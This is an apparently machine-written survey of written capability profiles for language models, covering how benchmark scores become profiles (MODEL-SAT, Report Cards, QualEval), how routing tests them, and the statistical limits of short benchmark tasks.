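# Written profiles of language-model abilities: how they are made from benchmark results, and whether they predict performance on new tasks

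## Benchmark scores, written profiles and what counts as a prediction

A capability profile describes what one language model does well and badly, based on its results on a set of tasks. A language model is a program that takes in text and generates text in reply. A written profile is a capability profile in natural language, which a person choosing a model can read as easily as another model can. The main use of a profile is forecasting. Running every available model on every new task takes time and money, and a good account of past results might let a reader estimate how a model will do on an instruction that nobody has yet given it. A forecaster is any system that takes a profile and an instruction and estimates the chance that the profiled model will succeed.

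### From benchmark to score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Every model answers the same questions, so their results can be compared. The usual score is accuracy, the number of right answers divided by the number of questions, so a model that solves 17 of 20 geometry problems has an accuracy of 85%. One of the most widely used benchmarks, MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), consists of multiple-choice questions in subjects ranging from high-school physics to machine learning.

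A score also depends on how the tester writes the prompt. In few-shot testing, the tester puts a few solved examples before the question to show the model what kind of answer to give. A 5-shot test has five examples and a zero-shot test has none. The examples don't change the model itself, but they can change its score considerably. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes a reporting format with one column for zero-shot results and another for all other results. Its sample card for OLMo 2, a small open model, lists a zero-shot score of 61.3 on MMLU in the first column and a score of 85.1 on the maths benchmark GSM8K, with eight worked examples, in the second.

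A single average over many benchmarks doesn't show where a model is strong. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 small models on 15 datasets. One of them, MiniCPM4.1-8B, solved 93.4% of the problems in MATH500, a mathematics set, and 32.9% of those in HumanEval, a programming set. Another, GLM-4-9B-chat, solved 49.8% and 74.4%. Their averages over the two sets are nearly equal, at 63.2% and 62.1%, and a programmer who chose the model with the higher average would get the one that did worse on programming.

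Reporting each benchmark separately fixes only part of this, because a single benchmark can itself mix different skills. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *EvalTree* that, within one set of maths problems, GPT-4o mini scored 75.1% on counting combinations and arrangements but 49.1% on analysing geometric relationships with trigonometry. The wording of questions also matters. According to *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026), two models that nearly tie when each question is worded one way can differ in how reliably they answer when the same question is worded several ways.

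### Three forms of profile

The plainest profile is a list of scores in words. Zhang, Zhan and Ye (2025), in *Capability Instruction Tuning*, build theirs from lines such as "The model achieves accuracy 85% on the task of 'Mathematics, Geometry, ...'", and feed them to a forecaster, MODEL-SAT. The lines come from 50 core tasks, a core task being one of the fixed tests that every model takes so that someone can write its profile. (Zhang and colleagues describe each core task as "20-shot". They appear to mean 20 test questions per task, not 20 worked examples.)

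A profile can also be a prose summary, like a teacher's end-of-term report. *Report Cards* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2024) used one language model to write such summaries of others. The card for Llama 3 70B on high-school physics describes "a solid understanding of Newton's laws" but adds that the model misunderstands the third law when it has to identify action-reaction pairs. The card gives no percentage, but it identifies a particular kind of mistake that a score of, say, 70% on physics would not reveal.

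The remaining form of profile is numerical and uses embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that represents a text, arranged so that texts with similar content have similar numbers. With just two numbers, a question about the area of a triangle might become (0.9, 0.1), one about the volume of a cone (0.8, 0.2), and one about the date of a treaty (0.1, 0.9). Real embeddings typically have several hundred numbers, and no single number has an obvious meaning. A model's profile can then be a set of question embeddings, each marked to show whether the model got that question right, such as (0.9, 0.1) right and (0.1, 0.9) wrong. *ICL-Router* (2025) describes a system of this type, in which vectors represent both the incoming question and the abilities of each candidate model. A program can compare such profiles quickly, but a person can't read them.

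Written profiles grew out of the model card. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that developers release each trained model with a one- or two-page record of its intended uses, evaluation data and results. Above all, they wanted developers to break results down by groups such as age, sex and skin type, because commercial face-recognition systems had failed far more often on some people than on others. Their two sample cards covered single-purpose systems, a smile detector and a detector of toxic comments. The template fits general-purpose language models less well because, as Dhar and colleagues point out, it does not prescribe how to tie each ability to a benchmark, a prompting method and a metric. For a while, the fullest accounts of what such models could do were long reports that people wrote by hand after reading many outputs. Then in 2024,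 Report Cards used a language model to write the profiles. In 2025, EvalTree sorted a benchmark's questions into a tree of skills and used the branches where a model did badly to produce a written list of its weaknesses. *RouteProfile* (2026) describes how to condense a model's family, its benchmark scores by domain and some representative questions into a profile of three to five sentences.

### Routing as a test

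Researchers usually test profiles through routing, which means sending each instruction to the model expected to handle it best. *The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes most routers as working in two steps. A predictor gives each candidate model a score for the instruction, and a selector picks the model with the highest score. If the predictor uses profiles, the accuracy of the resulting answers is a rough measure of how useful the profiles were.

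That accuracy means little without something to compare it to. A small example illustrates the usual comparisons. It has eight questions, four in maths and four in history, and two models whose results are already known.

| | 1 (maths) | 2 (maths) | 3 (maths) | 4 (maths) | 5 (history) | 6 (history) | 7 (history) | 8 (history) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | right | right | right | wrong | right | right | wrong | wrong | 5 of 8 |
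| Model B | wrong | wrong | wrong | right | wrong | right | right | right | 4 of 8 |

The floor is the expected score from choosing a model at random. For each question, this is the share of models that answered correctly, a definition that *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) also uses. Here the share is 1/2 on seven questions and 1 on question 6, which both models answered correctly. The total is 4.5 out of 8, or 56%.

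The best single model is the one with the highest average, used for everything. That is model A, with 62.5%.

Choosing the best model per dataset means using whichever model scored highest on each one. Here, that is model A for maths and model B for history. Each gets three of four questions right, so the overall score is 75%.

For each question, the per-question oracle picks a model that got it right, if there is one. On every question, at least one of the two models is right, so the oracle scores 100%.

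To get from 62.5% to 75%, a router only has to distinguish maths questions from history questions and pick the model that is better at each subject. To get above 75%, it has to predict errors on individual questions, such as model A's error on question 4, even though A is stronger at maths, and model B's error on question 5. A profile with one line per subject doesn't contain that information. All the baselines except random choice use the results that the router has to predict, so matching the best model per dataset is a respectable result for a real router.

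In practice, routers fall well short of the oracle. Lu and colleagues compared 21 routing methods on five benchmarks, and even the best configurations trailed the oracle by 10.6 to 29.4 percentage points. Lucky guesses inflated the oracle's score only slightly on the one benchmark where they checked, even though a large pool makes it likely that some model will guess right. When they sampled each model ten times and took the majority answer, the oracle's score fell from 82.7% to 81.7%.

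A random baseline can also be surprisingly strong. In *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*, Wang, White and colleagues (2026) at the company Fastino Labs tested six commercial routers in 14 settings against a random choice between two well-selected models, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Opus 5, mixed to match the router's cost. No router did better than the random mixture, and some did worse by more than ten points. They attribute this partly to the pools of candidate models, because many routers send questions to models that are never the best value at any price. A routing result therefore depends on the choice of candidates as well as the quality of the forecasts, which makes results from different pools hard to compare.

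### Ranking models and stating probabilities

Routing has a more basic limit as a test. *Litmus (Re)Agent* (2026) distinguishes two questions users ask, what score to expect and which model is likely to be best. Routing tests only answers to the second, because the selector picks the model with the highest predicted score, regardless of how high that score is.

Suppose that, for the eight questions, one forecaster gives model A a 75% chance on each maths question and 50% on each history question, and gives model B 25% and 75%. These are the true rates. A second forecaster gives 99% to the stronger model in each subject and 98% to the weaker one. Both forecasters would send maths questions to A and history questions to B, so both would get 75% of the questions answered correctly. Their probabilities differ greatly in accuracy, which can be measured with the Brier score, a standard measure.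 It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), so lower is better. Over the 16 pairs of model and question, the first forecaster scores 0.20 and the second 0.42, while forecasting 50% every time would score 0.25. The second forecaster would tell a user that model B has a 98% chance of answering a maths question correctly when the true rate is 25%, and the routing score would not reveal this error.

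A forecast can also be perfectly calibrated, meaning that the stated chances match the observed frequencies, and still be useless for choosing between models. Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma (2026), in *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction*, imagine a cheap model that is right 90% of the time, an expensive one that is right 99% of the time, and a router that cannot distinguish between requests. A forecast of 90% for the cheap model on every request is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't show which requests need the expensive model. To reach 98% accuracy overall, the router has to send at least 88.9% of requests to the expensive model. Even if that model costs 25 times as much, routing reduces the bill by a factor of only 1.12.

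The ordinary case lies between these extremes, with candidates that are nearly tied. A survey, *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026), describes how small errors in predicted scores then change which candidate is chosen, so a forecaster with decent probabilities can still route poorly. It therefore makes sense to measure forecasting and routing separately, as *LLM Router* (2026) does. It reports the Brier score, the accuracy and cost of routing, and AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure.

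### Three kinds of "unseen"

A forecast is a prediction only if the forecaster has not already seen the answer. Papers use the word "unseen" for three different situations. Suppose a forecaster has learned from the eight questions above. A ninth question, again on history, is an unseen question, meaning a new item from a known dataset. A set of law questions is an unseen dataset if the forecaster was not trained on any of it. A model C released next month is an unseen model.

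A forecaster may get the ninth question right using only the rule "history goes to B". That rule doesn't help with law, where the forecaster has to work out from the profiles whether legal questions draw on the same abilities as history or maths. Accuracy can fall steeply on unfamiliar questions. In *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026), a router chose the right size of model for 78.7% of questions from familiar sources, but for only 39.2% of those in MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. Even the 78.7% is less impressive than it looks, because a router could do about as well by always naming the one size that was the correct label for 79.3% of questions. The features that weighed most in this router's decisions were measures of question length.

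Success on law questions also does not show that the forecaster can handle model C. During training, it may have learned a good deal about A and B that is not in their profiles, but for C it has only the profile. *RLCascadeRouter* (2026) reports a test with new models. The experimenters replaced the three models that a trained router chose most often with three others, and gave the router short text descriptions of the new models but no further training. Average performance fell from 59.3% to 54.0%, so the router kept about 91% of its original performance. This is encouraging for written descriptions, but the experiment did not test the router on unfamiliar subject matter. To be useful for new models on new tasks, a forecaster has to pass both kinds of test, preferably at once.

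Researchers hold five views about what is needed to predict a model's performance on new tasks. The first is that a written list of scores is enough, provided that a forecaster learns how scores on core tasks relate to success on other instructions. The second is that prose summaries capture what scores leave out, such as the particular mistakes a model tends to make. The third is that vectors record abilities better than words do, because a short text must omit most of the detail in the results. The fourth is that a forecast also needs a rating of how much of each ability a question requires, on the same scales that describe the model. The fifth and most skeptical view is that the kind of question explains most of what anyone can forecast, so an elaborate profile adds little to knowing which model is best at maths and which at history.

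## The view that a written list of scores is enough to forecast success

On this view, a forecaster can use a model's results without anyone interpreting them first. The most direct attempt to do this is MODEL-SAT (Model Selection with Aptitude Test), which Zhang and colleagues at Nanjing University presented at the AAAI conference in 2025. The name alludes to the SAT, the American college admission test. The researchers observe that people who do well in its maths sections often go into careers that involve logical reasoning, so a short standard exam can be informative about work it never covered. They expect something similar of language models. A model that scores 80% in mathematics and 95% in legal principles, for example, may also be good at legal reasoning, even though no one has tested it on that.

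They also wanted to get the performance of a large model out of several small ones. They checked whether several older, smaller models could together answer the MMLU questions that GPT-4o got right. Phi-1, which has 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model, a rough measure of its size), got 27% of them right. Adding ChatGLM2 raised the share that at least one model got right to 45%, adding Zephyr raised it to 80%, and adding two more models raised it to 90%. A router that always sent each question to the right small model would therefore come close to GPT-4o, and might pass it, because the five models together also correctly answered nearly 80% of the questions that GPT-4o got wrong.

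Those figures overstate the small models' abilities. MMLU questions have four options, so one random guesser would cover 25% of any set of questions, two would cover 44%, and five would cover 76%. Phi-1 and ChatGLM2 did hardly better than two guessers, and the 80% coverage of GPT-4o's errors is barely above that of five. No profile can predict a lucky guess, so routing can improve results less than the coverage suggests.

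### Fifty short exams

MODEL-SAT's 50 core tasks are MMLU categories with 20 questions each, for a total of 1,000 questions. Zhang and colleagues avoided questions that most models get right or most get wrong. They gave the most weight to questions that about half the models fail, because these separate the models best. If there are 66 models, a question that 33 answer correctly distinguishes 33 × 33 = 1,089 pairs of models, while a question that 60 answer correctly distinguishes only 60 × 6 = 360.

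Choosing questions this way is sensible for a short exam, but it changes what the scores mean. A person who reads "55% on Math" will probably assume that the model solves about half of all maths problems. The same model might score much higher on an ordinary set, which includes the easy problems that nearly every model can do. A trained forecaster can learn to allow for this because every profile has the same bias, but a human reader can't unless someone explains how the questions were chosen. The selection also depends on the models available at the time. If later models answer almost all of the 1,000 questions correctly, their profiles will look nearly the same.

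For each task, Zhang and colleagues wrote a description of five keywords, and they then put the results into sentences. They call the complete input to the forecaster a capability instruction. It has three parts, which the example in Zhang and colleagues illustrates with a puzzle about chickens and rabbits:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Profile | "The model achieve 75% on Psychology, 55% on Math, 35% on Medicine", and so on through the list |
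| User instruction | A cage of chickens and rabbits has 10 heads and 28 legs in total. How many of each are there? |
| Closing question | "predict whether the model can handle test instruction by indicating 'Yes' or 'No'" |

The example shortens each task's keywords to a single word. The forecaster has to estimate whether a model with this profile would find the puzzle's answer, which is six chickens and four rabbits, but it doesn't have to solve the puzzle itself.

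Using MMLU limits what such a profile can contain. Its categories include computer science, but answering a multiple-choice question about algorithms is a different task from writing a program that runs. *ICL-Router* also objects that the profile is hand-crafted, so anyone who wants to use a different benchmark has to write new descriptions and must already know which abilities that benchmark measures.

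### From the profile to a probability

The forecaster consists of a text encoder, a connector and a small language model. The encoder is E5-Large, a program that turns text into an embedding. The language model is Phi-3-Mini, with 3.8 billion parameters. Its own inputs are also vectors, but of a different length from those that E5-Large produces, and the connector converts one into the other. In plain notation:

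profile vector = W × E(profile)

Here E(profile) is the embedding and W is a table of numbers that training adjusts. Multiplying by W makes each number in the output a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding. Suppose the encoder produced two numbers, (0.6, 0.2), and the language model took three as input. If the rows of W were (1, 0), (2, 1) and (0, −1), the result would be (0.6, 1.4, −0.2).

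The program then places the profile vector in front of the vectors for the words of the user's instruction and of the closing question, and Phi-3-Mini processes the whole sequence. Like any language model, it assigns a probability to each word that might come next. The forecast is the probability of one particular word:

forecast = P("Yes" | profile vector, instruction, closing question)

The paper's formula multiplies probabilities over every position after the profile. If taken literally, it would also score the wording of the instruction, but the paper's text describes the simpler quantity given here. Zhang and colleagues also tried replacing the word "Yes" with a small added layer that outputs a score directly.

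Abilities have no natural order, but a written list has to put them in one, and a language model may respond differently to the same scores if that order changes. To reduce this effect, the test results are randomly reordered twice and the forecasts are averaged. The router then sends the instruction to the model with the highest average.

The router chooses between the candidates before any of them answers the instruction. This is the main way it saves computing compared with re-ranking, in which every candidate writes an answer and another program picks the best one. The forecaster must still run separately for each candidate, so with five candidates and two orderings, Phi-3-Mini runs at least ten times per instruction. But each run only produces a probability for one word, which takes far less computing than writing a full answer.

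### Learning from successes and failures

To train the forecaster, Zhang and colleagues collected instructions from more than 20 datasets, an average of about 100 from each, covering language, reasoning, mathematics and medicine, among other areas. For each model, they used instructions it handled well as positive examples and those it handled badly as negative ones. They drew more examples from the stronger models, which a router is most likely to choose.

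A training batch contains one model's profile paired with k different instructions, of which one is positive and k − 1 are negative. The forecaster gives each pair a score, the probability of "Yes", and training adjusts it so that the positive one comes out on top. The quantity that training reduces, the loss, is:

loss = −log P(the forecaster picks the positive instruction)

Zhang and colleagues don't say how they turn the k scores into a probability of picking each instruction. The simplest way is to divide the positive instruction's score by the sum of all the scores. If the positive has a score of 0.60 and three negatives have 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, the probability of picking the positive is 0.60 / 1.20 = 0.5, and the loss is 0.69. Raising the positive's score to 0.90 lowers the loss to 0.51.

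The forecaster is trained to compare instructions for a single model, but the router uses its forecasts to compare models for a single instruction. Suppose the forecaster gives model B half of model A's score on every instruction. The loss in the example would be the same for both models, since halving all the scores in a batch leaves their ratios unchanged, yet the router would send everything to A. A forecaster could also reduce its loss without using the profile, by learning which instructions are easy for most models, which doesn't help the router choose between them. The fixed mix of one positive to k − 1 negatives also hides how often each model succeeds overall.

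Zhang and colleagues argue that the scores are comparable because the same forecaster produces all of them. That makes a common scale plausible, but the loss doesn't enforce one. The forecaster evidently learned something usable, since in their own tests, routing with it did better on average than using the best model per dataset. Still, it is safer to treat the probability of "Yes" as a score for ranking than as the actual chance of success.

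The first stage of training adjusted only the connector, using instructions from the same subject categories as MMLU. This is a common precaution, since a new connector starts with arbitrary values and could otherwise disrupt the encoder and the language model while it is still learning. The second stage adjusted all three components, with larger steps for the encoder and connector than for Phi-3-Mini.

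Zhang and colleagues also tried to remove lucky guesses from the training examples. If 60 models guess at random on a question with four options, about 15 will be right, and the forecaster would learn from 15 false successes. For hard questions that only a few models answered correctly, they rotated the order of the options and asked again, which they call a circle test. A model that always picks option B is right under only one of the four rotations, and one that guesses at random each time has a 1 in 256 chance of being right under all four.

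The number of models used is unclear. Zhang and colleagues report 66, but the size groups they list (60 models under 10 billion parameters, 15 between 10 and 20 billion, and 5 around 60 billion) add up to 80. Either way, the forecaster has only 66 or 80 profiles from which to learn how success on a given kind of instruction depends on 50 different scores. Adding more instructions doesn't add new combinations of scores. With so few models, a forecaster might learn that high scores generally go with success, but it has little chance of learning what an unusual combination, such as strength in law with weakness in maths, means for success.

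### The case for using text

The strongest practical argument for MODEL-SAT is that it can handle new models without retraining its forecaster. Many routers, including Model Spider, an earlier system by some of the same researchers, represent each model by a vector learned in training. When a new model comes out, such a router has no vector for it, and getting one takes a large record of the model's past results and more training. With MODEL-SAT, the new model answers the 1,000 core questions, which are multiple-choice, so the answers are easy to collect. A program then writes the model's scores into the standard sentences, and the forecaster can use the profile immediately.

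A written profile can also include facts that no test produced, such as which languages a model supports, whereas a column of scores has no place for them. The forecaster may not use such facts well, though, because the training profiles that Zhang and colleagues describe consist of test results.

Both advantages depend on the forecaster having learned a general relationship between scores and success that holds for new profiles. If it has instead learned to recognise particular models by their scores, a new profile will fit the format but the forecast will be poor. The scores must also be accurate enough to learn from.

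### How precise are 20 questions?

A model's score on 20 questions is partly luck, since another 20 from the same subject would have given a somewhat different result. The standard error measures how large this variation typically is. For an accuracy p on n questions, the usual formula is:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives a standard error of 4 percentage points for a model that solves half of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval. MODEL-SAT's tasks are much shorter. For a score of 80% on 20 questions, the same formula gives a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 20) = 0.089, or about 9 points.

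| Number of questions | Standard error at 80% | Standard error at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (one core task) | 8.9 points | 11.2 points |
| 100 (five core tasks) | 4.0 points | 5.0 points |
| 1,000 (all core tasks) | 1.3 points | 1.6 points |

The column for 50% is probably closer to the typical case, because Zhang and colleagues favoured questions that half the models fail.

In the example profile, the model scores 75% in psychology and 55% in maths. The standard error of this 20-point gap is about 15 points, so the profile is weak evidence that the model is better at psychology. The 35% in medicine is 7 right answers out of 20. A program guessing at random among four options would get at least 7 right about one time in five.

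With 50 such scores, some will look unusually high or low by chance alone. If a model had an 80% chance of answering each question correctly in every subject, its profile would still contain, on average, three or four tasks with scores of 95% or more and one or two with scores of 60% or less. A reader would mistake these chance differences for real strengths and weaknesses.

The usual formula can also understate the uncertainty in a score. It relies on the central limit theorem, a result about averages that works well for large samples. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue that methods based on the theorem usually make error bars far too small when a test has fewer than a few hundred questions. For example, if a model answers all 20 questions correctly, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the model's ability were known exactly. But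 a model with a true success rate of 86% would get 20 out of 20 about one time in twenty.

Comparisons between models can be more precise than the individual scores because all the models answer the same questions. If a task contains several unusually hard questions, every model's score falls, but the differences between scores change less. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) therefore recommends calculating differences question by question. Suppose model A gets 16 of 20 questions right and model B gets 13. If the scores are treated as results from two separate tests, the gap of 15 points has a standard error of about 14. If A alone was right on four questions and B alone on one, the question-by-question calculation reduces the standard error to about 11. MODEL-SAT probably gains less than this from the shared questions, because the method helps most when some questions are easy for nearly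 every model and others are hard for nearly every model. Zhang and colleagues tried to leave out such questions.

The profile can still reliably show a model's general level and its strength in broad areas, because the average over all 1,000 questions is precise and a forecaster can combine related tasks. Five maths categories together contain 100 questions, enough to bring the standard error at 80% accuracy down to 4 points. The finer detail, which is the reason for listing 50 tasks separately, is mostly too small to distinguish from noise. To reduce the standard error on each task to 3 points at 80% accuracy, a tester would need about 180 questions per task, or roughly 9,000 answers for each new model, and the method would lose much of its appeal as a quick test.

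A simpler improvement would be to include the uncertainty in the text. "80%" looks the same whether it comes from 20 questions or 2,000, but "16 of 20" shows the forecaster that the sample is small and the score deserves less weight. *SeLMRoute* (2026) raises a similar concern about sorting requests into fixed categories of ability. It argues that a hard label hides how uncertain the sorting was, and proposes passing on probabilities so that later steps can account for that uncertainty.

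### Does the forecaster use the words?

MODEL-SAT starts with a written list of scores that a person can read, but an encoder and a connector turn it into a vector before it reaches Phi-3-Mini, the language model that makes the forecast. Systems that use numerical profiles from the start also work from a vector, so MODEL-SAT does not directly test whether a written list is enough.

That conversion can lose a lot of information. The profiles of two models contain the same 50 task descriptions and differ only in the percentages, so the embeddings can distinguish the models only if they preserve those numbers. Text encoders are often bad at this. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) gave 13 encoders questions such as who owns over 15% of a company, and two answers that differed only in the number, such as a 20% stake and a 5% stake. An encoder passed if it placed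 the correct answer closer to the question. Average accuracy was 54%, where chance is 50%. On numbers with a percent sign, the five encoders of the same older, smaller type as E5-Large scored 51% to 55%, while the six built on large language models scored 57% to 70%.

Surrounding text made the numbers even harder to distinguish. When Deng and colleagues put whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 into a sentence about a shareholder, the embeddings of neighbouring numbers were almost identical, and much more alike than when the numbers were embedded alone. A profile with 50 lines of shared wording is an extreme case of this problem.

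This evidence counts only partly against MODEL-SAT. Deng and colleagues tested encoders as released, whereas Zhang and colleagues adjusted theirs in the second stage of training, which may have made it more sensitive to the scores. The test also measures how much a number affects the similarity between texts. An embedding could preserve a number without changing the similarity much, and the connector might still detect it. In the first stage, however, the encoder stays fixed, so the connector can learn only from the numerical information E5-Large already provides.

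The list of results may also be too long for the encoder. According to Hugging Face's *E5-large* model card, the encoder cuts off text after 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), which allows about ten tokens for each of the 50 tasks. Entries as short as "75% on Psychology" would fit, but full sentences with five keywords each would not, and the encoder would drop the tasks at the end of the list. Zhang and colleagues don't report how they handled the limit. If the encoder did cut the text, reordering the results would have changed which tasks it dropped, and the averaging would have made up for some of the loss.

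They did test one version close to this view, in which a language model reads the profile as ordinary text, with no encoder or connector. It routed less accurately than the full system, though better than random selection. They argue that a language model on its own doesn't connect scores with the meaning of instructions well enough, particularly when several abilities combine, and that the encoder helps it do so. But the full system also has more parameters, so the comparison doesn't show that the encoder's particular role caused the improvement.

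A test of whether the wording of a profile helps would keep the forecaster, the training data and the 50 scores the same, and change only whether the scores are given as sentences or as plain numbers. Zhang and colleagues come closest to this with some simpler forecasters that use features from RoBERTa, another text encoder. The best of these was a random forest, which combines many decision trees and works well on tables of figures. They attribute its relative success to the profile's resemblance to a table. This hints that the wording around the scores may contribute little, but these forecasters differ from MODEL-SAT in too many other ways to settle the question.

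Other groups' results don't settle the question either, because they come from rebuilt versions. ICL-Router's comparison uses a re-implementation, as does the work of Li and colleagues, who found the official release incomplete and wrote the core parts themselves. They kept the original order of training, with the connector first and then everything together. But they used an encoder and a language model of about 7 billion parameters each, and gave the connector two layers instead of one. Their version has about 14 billion adjustable parameters, against roughly 4.3 billion in the original. Its encoder is also built on a large language model, and encoders of that type did better with percentages in Deng and colleagues' test. It would therefore be hard to attribute a poor result to the rebuilt system's size, but the result could still reflect training details missing from the official release.

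## The view that prose summaries capture what scores leave out

A score shows how often a model fails, but not what goes wrong. Two models could each score 70% on high-school physics, one because it confuses forces with their reactions and the other because it makes errors in long calculations. MODEL-SAT's list of scores would have the same physics entry for both. A reader who knew the difference would expect the first model to have trouble explaining why a rifle recoils, and the second to have trouble with a tax return. The main argument for describing models in prose is that the kind of mistake a model makes can help a reader predict which other tasks it will find hard.

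Yang and colleagues, at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, make the fullest case for this view in Report Cards, the source of the card on Llama 3 70B's trouble with Newton's third law. They require a good card to be specific enough to tell one model from another, faithful to the model's real level of ability, and readable by people. They designed a separate test for each requirement.

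### How PRESS writes a card

Yang and colleagues wrote an algorithm called PRESS (Progressive Refinement for Effective Skill Summarization), in which a language model builds the card by summarising another model's answers in rounds. It works in rounds because the answers may be too long to fit in a single prompt, and even when they fit, a summary made in one pass tends to miss the subtler patterns.

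In the first round, a language model acting as evaluator reads a small batch of questions with the profiled model's answers and drafts a summary of that model's strengths and weaknesses. In each later round, the evaluator reads a new batch and summarizes that batch alone. The algorithm then either appends the new summary to the card or has the evaluator merge the two. If the profiled model got momentum problems wrong in the first batch and right in the second, a good merge would narrow the criticism, perhaps to collisions in two dimensions. According to the project page by Yang, Cui and colleagues, cards from the last round were significantly better than those from the first.

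Merging loses information about how often each error occurred. An error that turned up once in forty answers and one that turned up ten times can both end up as "sometimes confuses", and a later round can't recover the numbers. MODEL-SAT's scores are noisy, but a reader can work out the amount of noise.

### Matching cards to answers

Yang and colleagues used a matching game to test whether cards are specific. A language model receives the cards of two models and both models' unlabeled answers to a short quiz, and has to decide which answers belong to which card. The evaluator did not use the quiz questions to write the cards. For each topic, Yang and colleagues ran 240 trials on each of the 36 possible pairs of nine models, for a total of 8,640.

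Guessing at random would be right half the time. A better baseline ignores the cards and always credits the model that is stronger overall with the better set of answers. Its accuracy depends on the gap between the two models. If one model answers 80% of questions correctly and the other 50%, the baseline is right about 77% of the time on a three-question quiz, counting ties as coin flips. If the models answer 70% and 60% correctly, it is right about 60% of the time. Another baseline replaces each card with a few raw examples of the model's past answers.

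| What the guesser has to go on | Average accuracy, seven MMLU topics |
|---|---|
| Report Cards written by PRESS | 0.686 |
| Which model is stronger | 0.669 |
| Raw examples of each model's answers | 0.627 |
| Nothing (chance) | 0.50 |

The cards beat the simple rule by 1.7 percentage points. Knowing only which model is stronger is enough to get about nine-tenths of the cards' advantage over chance. The margin is probably not due to lucky guesses, since the seven topics together have 60,480 trials, and an average over that many independent trials would have a standard error of about 0.2 points. But the trials aren't independent, because they reuse the same nine models, and a few pairs with very distinctive cards could account for the whole difference.

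So on these topics, the cards contain only a little information beyond a model's overall strength, which is a weak result for a method meant to capture what scores leave out.

The game is also easier than forecasting in one respect, because the guesser sees the model's answers, while a forecaster sees only the questions. If a card lists skipping steps in algebra as a model's habit, the guesser could recognise that habit in an answer without having any idea whether the model would get the question right. Yang and colleagues also tested each card only with new questions on its own subject, such as high-school physics, so the results apply to unseen questions on a known topic. They did not test cards on new topics, such as a physics card on chemistry questions, where knowing the kind of mistake was supposed to help most.

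### Style gets in the way

Raw examples did better than cards on two other sets of questions, a questionnaire about the attitudes of AI systems to safety risks and a set on Chinese grammar. Raw examples preserve a model's writing style, such as its usual opening phrases or its use of bullet points, and a guesser can match that style without understanding the content.

Yang and colleagues checked this by having the quiz answers rewritten in a neutral style that kept their content. The raw examples then lost much of their advantage, and the cards made with PRESS became the most accurate method. This is better evidence for cards than the MMLU averages, since it suggests that cards describe what a model does in its answers, not just how it sounds. The result also means that matching accuracy is a poor guide to a profile's value unless the experimenter controls for style.

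Differences in style can identify a model more reliably than they predict which answer a user will prefer. *VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to compare the answers of two others and name the traits on which they differed, such as formal versus friendly. Other models then scored each pair of answers on every trait. On conversations with Llama 3 70B and GPT-4, these scores identified which model had written which answer 80% of the time but predicted the user's preferred answer only 61% of the time, where chance is 50%.

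Dunlap and colleagues also compared their method's findings with those of 200 human annotators, who had studied how GPT-3.5's answers differed from people's. The method found most of the traits that the annotators had listed. One of the two it missed was that GPT-3.5 may make up facts, which matters far more for predicting success than its tone.

### Overall level and readability

The second test, of faithfulness, uses Elo ratings, a system from chess that turns the results of many pairwise contests into one number per player. A judge model reads the cards of two models and picks the more capable one, and repeated comparisons give each model a rating based on its cards alone. Yang and colleagues compared these ratings with ones based on the models' real answers, using R², the share of the variation in one set of ratings that a straight-line relationship with the other set explains.

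The card-based ratings agreed with the real ones better than the alternatives did, and needed the fewest comparisons. This agreement is a useful check that the evaluator hasn't overrated a weak model or overemphasized the rare errors of a strong one. But it can't show that prose adds anything to scores. On a topic with right and wrong answers, a list of nine accuracies would agree with the real ratings almost perfectly, because those ratings also reflect accuracy.

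In the third test, 18 volunteers who knew the subject matter made 230 judgements of the cards, rating their clarity, relevance and informativeness from 1 to 5. The average ratings were above 4, and slightly lower for the MMLU topics than for the safety questionnaire. None of the judgements was a prediction of the model's behaviour, and a reader can find a card clear and informative but still predict that behaviour wrongly.

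### Putting numbers behind the names

PRESS lets the evaluator decide what to mention. Several other methods are stricter: they sort a benchmark's questions into named groups, measure the model's accuracy in each, and report only the groups where it does unusually well or badly. The result is shorter and drier than a card, but a reader can trace every phrase to a set of questions.

Choosing the groups is the hard part. *QualEval* (Murahari, Deshpande and colleagues, 2023) has a language model read the questions in batches of five and propose domains, such as sorting or list manipulation, and sub-tasks, such as handling loops. The model then prunes its suggestions to 15 and scores how relevant each label is to each question. A linear program (a method for finding the best solution under fixed limits) uses these scores to assign two domains and two sub-tasks to every question. One of the limits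 keeps each label about as common as the model estimated. If the model estimated that 12% of 500 questions involve lists, list manipulation should receive 120 of the 1,000 domain labels, and the program must assign it between 108 and 132. Without this limit, rare domains might get no questions. Three machine-learning practitioners checked 100 questions and judged 84% of the domain labels and 90% of the sub-task labels correct. Finally, the language model turns the accuracies for these groups into written advice.

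Labels based on the text of a question can miss the skills needed to solve it. A question with a picture of sheet music looks like a music question, but the solver may fail at reading the symbols or counting intervals. To identify these skills, Moayeri, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Unearthing Skill-Level Insights for Understanding Trade-Offs of Foundation Models*, had GPT-4o write out a step-by-step solution to each question and name the skill used in each step. They did this for 46,000 questions from 12 benchmarks, most of them with images, and got 128,000 distinct skill names. A "skill-slice" is the set of all questions that share a skill, whichever benchmark they come from, and 278 slices had at least 100 questions.

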